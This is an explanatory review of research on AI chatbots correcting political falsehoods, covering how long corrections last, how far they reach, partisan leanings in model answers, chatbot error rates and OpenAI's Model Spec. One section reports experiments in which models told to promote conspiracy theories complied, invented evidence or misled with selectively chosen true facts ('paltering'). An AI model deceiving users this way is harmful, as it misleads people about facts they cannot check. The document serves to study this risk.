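Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on an October 2026 test in which researchers told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface rather than ChatGPT. The result doesn't show how either model would treat a false claim, but Grok's answers may now match its reputation better than they did in 2025.

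Republicans can evidently admire an AI company and still think that its chatbot leans left. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, according to Axios (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats' views of AI companies had worsened while Republicans' had improved. Yet in the economics experiment, Republicans who had seen no warning were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

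Most people in that group still had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If more of them come to see it as an opponent, its corrections will probably become less persuasive, as they did after the warnings. Democrats' opinions of it may have more room to worsen, because fewer of them started out suspicious. The strong warning reduced persuasion more among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

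Assistants might also come to seem friendlier to their users' politics, because they can adapt to each user. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with and without memory of past conversations. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports in a preliminary analysis that memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Few users would notice this shift, which is about 0.1 points on a scale from −3 to +3. It came from what the answers emphasised, since ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

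## How long corrections last and what else they change

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave within minutes of a correction. When researchers ask again weeks or months later, people have usually returned at least partway to their earlier beliefs. The effects of AI conversations often last for weeks, but how much remains varies widely. In the longest follow-up, about a seventh of the initial effect remained. People who give up a false claim often keep their related political opinions.

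### Forgetting and repetition

In April 2011, Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate from Hawaii to answer the rumour that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who said he was born in the United States rose at once. By 2012, Nyhan notes, it had fallen back to its earlier level, although few political myths are disproved so clearly. National polls can't show why. People may have forgotten about the certificate or kept hearing the rumour.

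The effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 faded within weeks. Americans and Britons read four articles that debunked claims such as that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon. Compared with people who read unrelated articles, they rated the false claims about 30 percent less accurate in the United States and 45 percent less in Great Britain. By the next survey, the difference had disappeared. The American results rule out a remaining effect of more than about 0.08 standard deviations. Some people reread the fact-checks in that second survey, which lowered their belief again but did not make the effect last longer.

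Nyhan thinks party leaders are a large part of why false beliefs persist. A correction typically reaches a person once, if at all, while politicians and media on the person's own side may repeat the false claim for years. Forgetting and repetition affect an experiment's results differently. Suppose a correction lowers belief in a claim from 80 to 65, and half of that effect fades over the next month. Meanwhile, everyone hears speeches that raise belief by 9 points.

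| | Before | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected group | 80 | 65 | 81.5 |
| Comparison group | 80 | 80 | 89 |

A month later, the treatment effect is still 7.5 points, but the corrected group believes the claim more than it did at the start. Corrections can therefore have a lasting effect in an experiment even when polls show no drop in belief.

### What remains after an AI conversation

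The most durable result comes from the 2024 conspiracy experiments. In the first, Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief in their theory again after 10 days and two months. Neither rating differed significantly from the one given at the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of a little over 2 points.

About 14 percent of participants did not complete the follow-up, and they might have been the ones who had gone back to their theory. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that all of them had returned to their first rating. Under that assumption, the effect was 12.7 points (95 percent interval 9.5 to 15.9), compared with 16.8 right after the conversation. The assumption itself accounts for most of that drop, because losing the whole effect in 14 percent of people would lower 16.8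 points to about 14.4. These figures predate the correction of the paper's data.

Later studies found more fading. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month after GPT-4o had argued with their British participants about policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after a conversation, 2,782 people again rated their views on British policy issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The next table compares these results with those from studies described earlier.

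| Subject of the AI's arguments | Time until follow-up | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory of the person's choice | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Election rumours, with a warning in advance | 1 to 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 1 month | About half |
| Reservations about climate change | 1 month | 36% |
| Climate scepticism in general | 2 weeks | None |
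| British policy issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| British policy issues, several models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The two British results suggest that people lose most of the effect early and keep a small part of it for a long time. If they lost 60 percent of the remaining effect each month, only about 0.01 percent of the original effect would be left after ten months, far less than the 14 percent observed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

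It is unclear why the 2024 result lasted so well. Few politicians campaign on the Moon landings, so participants may have heard little afterwards to revive their belief, whereas climate and policy arguments are regularly in the news. But party speeches rarely feature antisemitic theories either, and half of the effect on belief in those theories was gone in a month. Participants in the 2024 experiment also answered the same question four times, and some may have repeated an earlier answer from memory.

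These lasting effects reduce the worry that people merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people would have little reason to do so again ten months later.

It is less clear whether the effects of AI conversations last longer than those of other kinds of persuasion. In the British study, human persuaders had a smaller initial effect than the AI, and only about 5 percent of it remained, too little to detect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in favour of immigration with a video of a human advocate. Both still had an effect five weeks later, with no detectable difference between them. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) tested corrections of common myths outside politics, and an AI dialogue at first did better than a textbook-style correction. Two months later its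 advantage had shrunk, though both groups remained more accurate than a comparison group. The AI's main advantage may be a larger initial effect.

### Whether doubt carries over to the next rumour

The studies of the Trump and Kirk shootings also had follow-ups, but in these, participants answered questions about other events and theories instead of the theory they had discussed. The follow-ups therefore measured whether the corrections affected other beliefs, not how long the corrections lasted.

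Two months after the rally shooting, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of their original conspiracy believers about this incident. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the comparison group's odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.78). If 60 percent of the comparison group said this, about 42 percent of the debunking group would have. The result was similar for the belief that only a few powerful people would ever know what happened.

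The Kirk follow-up did not replicate this result. Two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot people at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan and set fire to it. Of the 1,042 believers in the Kirk experiment, 872 answered questions about the attack. Belief in a conspiracy behind it was only 0.46 points lower in the debunking group, with an interval from −3.30 to 2.37. The debunking group did score 3.33 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as that hidden groups control world events. That difference was barely significant, and when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned, it fell to 2.34 points and was no longer significant.

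The Kirk study is the stronger test because the researchers registered its follow-up in advance and it had three times as many people. However, fewer participants initially suspected a plot behind the church attack, which left less room for an effect. After two months, the 2024 experiment still showed a spillover of about 5 points to other theories that participants had believed.

Costello and colleagues also report a "persistence" estimate for the Kirk study, which looks more encouraging. It comes from an equation of this form:

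belief at follow-up = constant + a × (rating before) + b × (rating right after)

Here b is meant to show how much of a person's immediate change remains later. It was 0.12 for the church attack and 0.19 for other popular conspiracy beliefs, both statistically significant. But nobody randomly assigned how much each person changed, so anything that affects both later ratings but not the first can produce a positive b. Costello and colleagues therefore call the result only suggestive.

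Noisy answers are enough to produce one. Imagine that nobody's belief in a claim ever changes. People's real beliefs have a standard deviation of 15 points, and every rating misses the real belief by a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The second rating still helps to predict the third, because it is another measurement of the same real belief. In this case b is

15² / (2 × 15² + 10²) = 225 / 550 ≈ 0.41.

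A researcher could conclude that 41 percent of the change had persisted when nothing had changed. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but it takes many more people to detect a small remaining effect.

Debunking one false claim also doesn't seem to teach people to spot others. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people were 21 percentage points more accurate at judging items with an AI's help. But their accuracy when judging new items alone right after the AI conversation had fallen by 15.3 points by the fourth week, mostly because they missed fake content. Their accuracy before each session's conversation did not change significantly, so they may have been relying on the AI temporarily rather than losing an ability.

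### How many believers a correction reaches

However long a correction's effects last, it cannot change the beliefs of people who never see it. Nyhan cites browsing data from the weeks before the 2016 American election. Fact-checkers had examined some of the articles on untrustworthy websites, but only 3 percent of the people who read one of those articles also read the fact-check. Fewer than half of the people who visited untrustworthy websites visited any of the main national fact-checking sites.

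An AI dialogue that lowers belief by 12 points but reaches 3 percent of believers would lower the average among all believers by 0.36 points (0.03 × 12). If only 14 percent of that effect remained the following year, the average would be down by 0.05 points. The dialogue would have to reach a quarter of all believers to lower the average by 3 points, even briefly. A party leader whose speeches raised belief by half a point in everyone would more than cancel the 0.36-point drop.

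The people who seek out corrections are also often not the ones who most need them. Americans with the most conservative news diets got about a fifth of the news they read online from untrustworthy websites before the 2016 election, but the public debunking chatbot described earlier attracted mainly Democrats. Grok's fact-checks on X have a better chance of appearing where a false claim is spreading, because its replies are public, but someone has to request them first.

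Corrected people might extend the reach of a correction. In the second 2024 experiment, participants who had been through the debunking dialogue were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Costello and colleagues measured only intentions, but if participants acted on them, they would hear the theory less often, which might slow the return of their old belief. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory, which was low to begin with, did not change significantly.

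### Whether a corrected fact changes opinions and votes

Ordinary fact-checks tend to make people's beliefs more accurate without reducing their support for the politician being corrected. In the study mentioned earlier, Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood found that correcting Trump's claims made his supporters more accurate without making them like him less. Swire and colleagues found in 2017 that Trump's supporters believed his false statements less after a correction but still planned to vote for him. In France, Barrera and colleagues tested fact-checks of Marine Le Pen's statements about immigration during the 2017 presidential campaign. Voters learned the correct facts, but their support for her did not fall.

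One reason is that people can accept a fact and interpret it in their side's favour. Nyhan describes people who changed their view of the facts but assigned blame along party lines. The claim may also not have been why a voter supported the politician. If ten considerations count equally towards someone's support for a candidate, a correction that makes one of them 13 points less favourable lowers support by 1.3 points. Most experiments are too small to detect a change of that size.

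Nyhan notes that people whose belief in climate change increased in experiments also tended to support more action against it. Among the AI dialogues described earlier, those about antisemitic theories improved some people's opinions of Jews, but those about the 2020 election did not significantly reduce Republicans' hostility to Democrats.

Corrections of single claims have also failed to restore general confidence in elections. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) review several attempts in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. After Arizona's 2022 election for governor, for example, fact-checks convinced people that particular fraud claims were false but did not change their broader beliefs about fraud.

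Stagnaro and colleagues suspected people needed far more information. In the four days before the 2024 election, they gave 871 Republicans a course of about 24 short units. About half studied election security and fraud claims made by both parties, while the others studied the three branches of government. Everyone could ask an AI tutor for explanations and had an incentive to learn the facts, but not to change their beliefs.

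| Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Gain, everyone | Gain, those who began below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| American elections are sound | 9.6 | 14.7 |
| The 2020 election was sound | 10.9 | 15.2 |

The course also raised confidence in the coming 2024 election by 8.5 points, though its material did not discuss that election. These effects are much larger than the 3 to 4 points by which a single AI dialogue reduced belief that fraud had decided the 2020 result, but the questions differ, so this comparison is rough. Participants who scored better on the final test changed their minds more, which fits the idea that learning mattered, though people who were already open to the material may have studied it harder. Because both groups had the AI tutor, the experiment doesn't show what the tutor contributed.

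The effects were still present two weeks later, after the election. That is encouraging, but Trump had won, so Republicans had much less reason to say the vote was rigged and were less likely to hear that it was. The course would have faced a harder test if he had lost.

### Conversations aimed at opinions

An AI can change political opinions more directly by arguing about the opinion itself. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports the candidate experiments mentioned earlier, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025. The next table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate when the AI had argued for that candidate rather than for the opponent.

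| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure combines the effects of both AIs, so a single conversation moved people less. In the United States, the share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation in her favour, and the share who would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one in his.

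Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent responded. Their main estimate is that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. However, this estimate is a persistence coefficient like the one in the Kirk study (0.34), and noise could produce a figure of that size. When the randomly assigned groups were compared, 26 percent of the effect remained, which was not significantly different from zero. The results for voting intentions were inconsistent. People who had heard the case for Harris were still 3 points more likely to say they would vote for her, about the same as right after the conversation, but the effect on voting for Trump was gone. There is no obvious reason for one effect to last in full and the other to disappear, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

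In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) gave the AI a different goal, to move people toward the middle. In the first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter left out people who had chosen the midpoint (keep support as it was). GPT-4o then either argued for the midpoint or encouraged people in the view they already held.

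After the persuasive conversation, 33 percent of people had moved closer to the middle, compared with 9 percent after the encouraging one. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 points more after the persuasive conversation. The encouraging chatbot, an unusual comparison because it reinforced people's views, does not seem to have exaggerated the effect by making them more extreme. Only 7 percent of that group moved further from the middle.

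About a month later, 70 percent of the participants took a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study, with a different researcher's name and a new design. The effect was still statistically significant, and the disguise makes it unlikely that people were trying to please the researcher.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, gives less reason to prefer a chatbot. People who read a list of arguments moved 0.24 points toward the middle, those who talked to an AI with the same arguments moved 0.14, and those who talked to a paid human persuader moved 0.10. These differences were not significant. Every group received some form of persuasion, so some of the movement may have happened without it.

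People can move toward the middle of a policy scale without becoming more accurate. The middle is a compromise between opinions, while a false claim about vote counting stays false even if half the country believes it. Walter's results, like Lin and colleagues', show that opinions can move when the AI argues about them, but they don't show that correcting a fact would have moved them.

### Behaviour and renewed party messages

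People's behavior has been harder to change than their stated views. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, too few people clicked a link to contact their representative for the groups to be compared. In the immigration experiment, participants could share a dollar with someone who held the opposite opinion, and they gave about 20 to 25 cents whichever kind of persuasion they had received. The study could have missed differences smaller than about 7 cents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, however, people who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had an unrelated chat. Four and a half months later, when participants made a new donation decision, the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or professional fundraisers, and no difference between the two. Lin and colleagues asked about voting but did not observe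 anyone's vote.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether corrections last when a party keeps promoting the false belief. Most of these follow-ups track the effects of one conversation for a few weeks, and none controlled how often participants encountered the false claim again. If belief returns, researchers can't tell whether people forgot the evidence or were swayed by new messages from their own side. The cause may determine whether people need reminders of the evidence or answers to new arguments.

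An experiment could separate the effects of forgetting and repetition by randomly assigning both the correction and what people see afterward. Some Republicans who believed that fraud decided the 2020 election would have a debunking dialogue and some would not. Over the next six months, half of each group would receive regular clips of Republican politicians repeating the claim, and the other half would receive clips on other subjects. Repetition would explain the decline if the dialogue's effect shrank only among people who saw the fraud clips, and forgetting would explain it if the effect shrank equally in both halves. Researchers would need a large sample, because a drop in the effect from 4 points to 1 is hard to detect, and they would have to correct the claim for everyone at the end.

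## What happens when the assistant is wrong or told to mislead

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI argued for what was true. People seem to change their minds because of the evidence an AI gives them, but few can check that evidence during a conversation. When researchers told models to argue for conspiracy theories, undecided people's belief in the theories rose about as much as other people's belief fell after debunking. Telling the models to use only accurate arguments removed more than half of this effect. Assistants also make unintended mistakes. In recent tests they usually rejected well-known political falsehoods, but they were less reliable on new claims, images and voting rules.

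### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave their reasons for believing and doubting it, and rated it from 0 to 100. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. Half of them, chosen at random, got a model that argued against the theory, and the other half got one that promoted it. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2 percent as true.

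The researchers chose undecided people so that both groups would be alike. If they had debunked theories for believers and promoted them to sceptics, they would have been comparing two very different groups.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to be truthful.

| Model | Participants | Rise after promotion, in points | Fall after debunking, in points |
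|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the effects of promoting and debunking the theory was small enough to be due to chance. The standard model's safeguards rarely prevented promotion, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was instructed to.

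None of the experiments had a control group that talked to the AI about something else, so it is uncertain how much of the roughly 26-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment (13.6 + 12.1) came from a rise in belief and how much from a fall. Control groups in the 2024 conspiracy experiments hardly changed, so ordinary drift probably had little effect here.

Debunking produced very large changes more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 percent after promotion. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. But the rating scale could explain part of the difference. The average first rating was 55, so people had more room to move down than up, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

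People in the first two experiments also preferred the AI that promoted the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI in the first experiment), found it less adversarial, felt they had learned more from it and did not consider it more biased. One reason may be that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so only the debunking AI had to disagree with them. Whatever the reason, users' ratings are a poor way to find out whether an assistant is misleading them.

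### An instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This is a truth constraint, an instruction or trained disposition that limits a model to accurate claims. The rise in belief when the model promoted a theory shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6 (95 percent interval 2.5 to 6.6), while debunking worked about as well as before. The share of false claims in the model's arguments for a theory fell from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent.

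Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not do as it was told. In about 15 percent of the conversations, it failed to argue for the theory. When the researchers read 60 of these, they found that it had often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations, which accounts for about half of the 7.3-point reduction:

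0.148 × (11.9 + 14.4) ≈ 3.9 points

In the remaining conversations, the model did argue for the theory, and belief rose by about 8 points. It mostly used true statements arranged to mislead, a practice known as paltering. For example, a model arguing that officials rigged an election could truthfully report that counting paused overnight and that a different candidate was ahead by morning, while leaving out that the late votes were postal ballots from a large city.

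Models could persuade people without making many false claims, even when they were free to invent evidence. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A fact-checker checking such a conversation claim by claim might find little to correct. The fact-check of 128 claims from the 2024 debunking dialogues had the same weakness. It could detect false statements but not a misleading selection of true ones, although that matters less when the theory being argued against is false.

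The evidence for the truth constraint is limited because the researchers recruited the second and third samples separately, so the comparison between them is not randomised. They also did not register the third experiment in advance. The third sample was about 11 years younger on average, but age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. Debunking also worked about equally well in both samples, so a difference between them is unlikely to explain such a large drop in only the effect of promotion.

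### Four models with the same instructions

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Each model had its developer's normal safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The next table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims |
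|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. The other three models mostly did what the researchers asked. When told to debunk the theory, those three lowered belief in it by 17 to 25 points.

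Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini did, though the share of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. This is more evidence that a model can mislead people without relying mainly on falsehoods.

The table is mainly useful for comparing models under identical instructions. It is not a guide to how today's assistants would respond, because developers have since released newer versions of all four models. GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can resist an order to mislead, but the other results show that developers can't assume their usual safeguards will make a model do so.

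### Corrections afterwards and what people would share

The researchers then tried to correct the false beliefs. Everyone in the promotion groups read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, then talked to GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during this correction and ended 5.8 points lower than before the study. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10 percent after the correction.

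That was close to an ideal correction. It came within minutes and addressed the exact claims the person had just heard, and the person knew that the AI had probably deceived them. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out. The person also gave their last rating right after the correction, so it is unclear which of the two conversations would have influenced them more a month later.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

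Promotion had much less effect on sharing. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. The share fell by 20.8 points when GPT-5.2 was supposed to be promoting the theory. Even in conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did.

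Costello and colleagues think people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This fits their finding that debunking still affected sharing more than promotion did among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued. But participants didn't actually post anything, and they may have guessed that researchers disapprove of spreading conspiracy theories, which would enlarge the effect of debunking on their answers and shrink the effect of promotion.

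All four experiments studied undecided people rather than committed partisans. Party identification and conservatism did not reliably predict how much their beliefs changed. But a Republican who is already 90 percent sure that the 2020 election was stolen can't become much surer, and one who doubts it might resist an AI that says it was. People who want a rumour to be true but haven't made up their minds might be the easiest to mislead, but the experiments did not examine them separately.

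### Mistakes that nobody intended

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about accidental errors. Americans saw true and false political headlines, some with a fact-check from an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people significantly better on average at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did.

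People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT called them false, and they believed false headlines more when it was unsure. The second reaction can be reasonable. If a fact-checker usually spots falsehoods, a reader may take its failure to call a headline false as a sign that the headline is true.

That version of ChatGPT also gave uncertain verdicts on most of the true headlines, a problem newer systems have largely overcome. The two partisan bots labelled most true headlines correctly, but people still followed their wrong verdicts.

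Web search has brought its own errors. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots every year. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that ten chatbots repeated a false claim in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. The Decoder points out that debunking improved too. If every answer was a refusal, a debunk or a repetition, the chatbots debunked 51 percent of the claims in 2024 and 65 percent in 2025.

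Whether the chatbots got worse therefore depends on how one counts refusals. The failure rate nearly doubled if refusals are considered harmless, but it fell from 49 to 35 percent if they count as failures to correct the user. Excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from about 26 percent (18/69) to 35 percent.

### Tests of current assistants

Newer tests suggest that assistants are fairly good at rejecting political falsehoods that others have already debunked. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. Their leading questions were based on false or misleading claims about elections in ten American states, on subjects such as non-citizen voting and tampering with voter rolls. In English, the models refuted the claim in 91 percent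 of answers and affirmed it in 1 percent. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that chatbots also consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

The models did best on specific stories of past fraud, which journalists had covered heavily, and worse on vaguer worries. Five of the six failed to refute the premise of a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a best-case scenario because they asked about well-known controversies and sent only one message each time. A user who keeps arguing might get the model to agree.

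For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. But when asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI credited the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

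An assistant does not have to be wrong very often to lose much of its benefit. Suppose it lowers belief in a false claim by 12 points when it is right and raises belief by 12 points when it is wrong, roughly the effects on undecided people in the GPT-4o experiments. If it is wrong a quarter of the time, its average effect is only half as large:

0.75 × 12 − 0.25 × 12 = 6 points

This estimate is pessimistic, because NPR's failures include answers that were only partly wrong, and an assistant that repeats a rumour by mistake seldom argues for it as hard as a model told to persuade.

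Assistants have more trouble with claims that nobody has checked yet. Starting in February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were investigating, just before publishing their own article. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, many about images or video. For example, ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and most of the models accepted a fake picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real.

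When the reporters asked again after publication, some chatbots had corrected themselves, often by citing Full Fact's article, but others repeated the error. So AI corrections depend partly on human fact-checkers and are weakest in the first hours or days of a rumour, when believers might be easiest to persuade. In October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims while people were already voting.

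### Why the error rates differ so much

Other tests asked about the rules of voting. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 percent of answers in October were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the results for NPR just before the November midterm elections. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it got similar results on the web version.

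The next table shows how much the published failure rates vary.

| Source | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Leading questions about election falsehoods | Not refuting the claim | 9% |
| Gardner | Voting rules | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| NPR | Recent foreign propaganda | A false or muddled answer | About 25% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules and procedures | A wrong, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% |

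Comparing these rates is not a valid way to rank assistants or measure progress. Much of the difference between the two tests on voting rules comes from incomplete answers. If only wrong and outdated answers count, the 29 percent falls to 12 percent, close to Gardner's figure. In an even stricter test by the company Forum AI, 90 percent of answers about elections failed because of problems with accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Only about 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error.

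Error rates also depend on the choice of questions. Gardner's researchers took theirs from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately included states that had recently changed their voting rules, where outdated answers are more likely. Full Fact's 39 errors can't be converted into a rate because the charity did not publish the total number of answers.

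AI companies have also disputed how their assistants were tested. Full Fact tested Gemini models through developer access. Google objected that those models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. By then Full Fact had published its articles, which the website could have used. OpenAI objected that the reporters had sent links to social media posts rather than the images and videos themselves.

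Tests that ask assistants about voting rules are also only indirectly relevant to politically motivated beliefs. Few people have a partisan reason to get a registration deadline wrong, and an assistant can give wrong deadlines but still rebut claims about stolen elections well. The tests based on false claims are a better guide to how well assistants correct such beliefs, although they evaluate the assistants' answers, not whether people believed them.

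### Friendly answers and false information

How an assistant talks can affect whether people notice its mistakes. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave each person false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made implausible claims, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy.

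Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some could click a button to check the answer, some had to click it before continuing, and the rest had none of these. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button avoids this problem.

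The experiment was about health. With political claims, people may be quicker to check those they dislike and less likely to check those that suit their side, so an assistant's errors that favor their side would go uncorrected. Checking also protects less against true statements arranged to mislead, because each statement would turn out to be true.

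## What the evidence implies for how assistants should behave

AI companies have to decide what their assistants should do when a user states a political falsehood. The experiments show which kinds of reply change beliefs, but they can't show whether a company ought to change its users' beliefs. OpenAI has published guidance that its models should correct the facts without trying to persuade anyone. The experiments suggest that this can work if the model gives specific evidence and doesn't just state the consensus.

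### OpenAI's rules on facts and persuasion

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as a default in the first version, from May 2024. By February 2025, OpenAI had adopted a broader principle, "Seek the truth together", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains as helping users make their own best decisions without steering them toward an agenda.

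In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) treats factual and moral questions differently. On factual questions, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support and answer plainly when no valid opposing view exists. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the main perspectives without taking a side, but it should clearly condemn violations of basic human rights such as slavery. The facts in an answer should not change because the user reveals an opinion. A model may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but it should not try to talk the user out of believing it.

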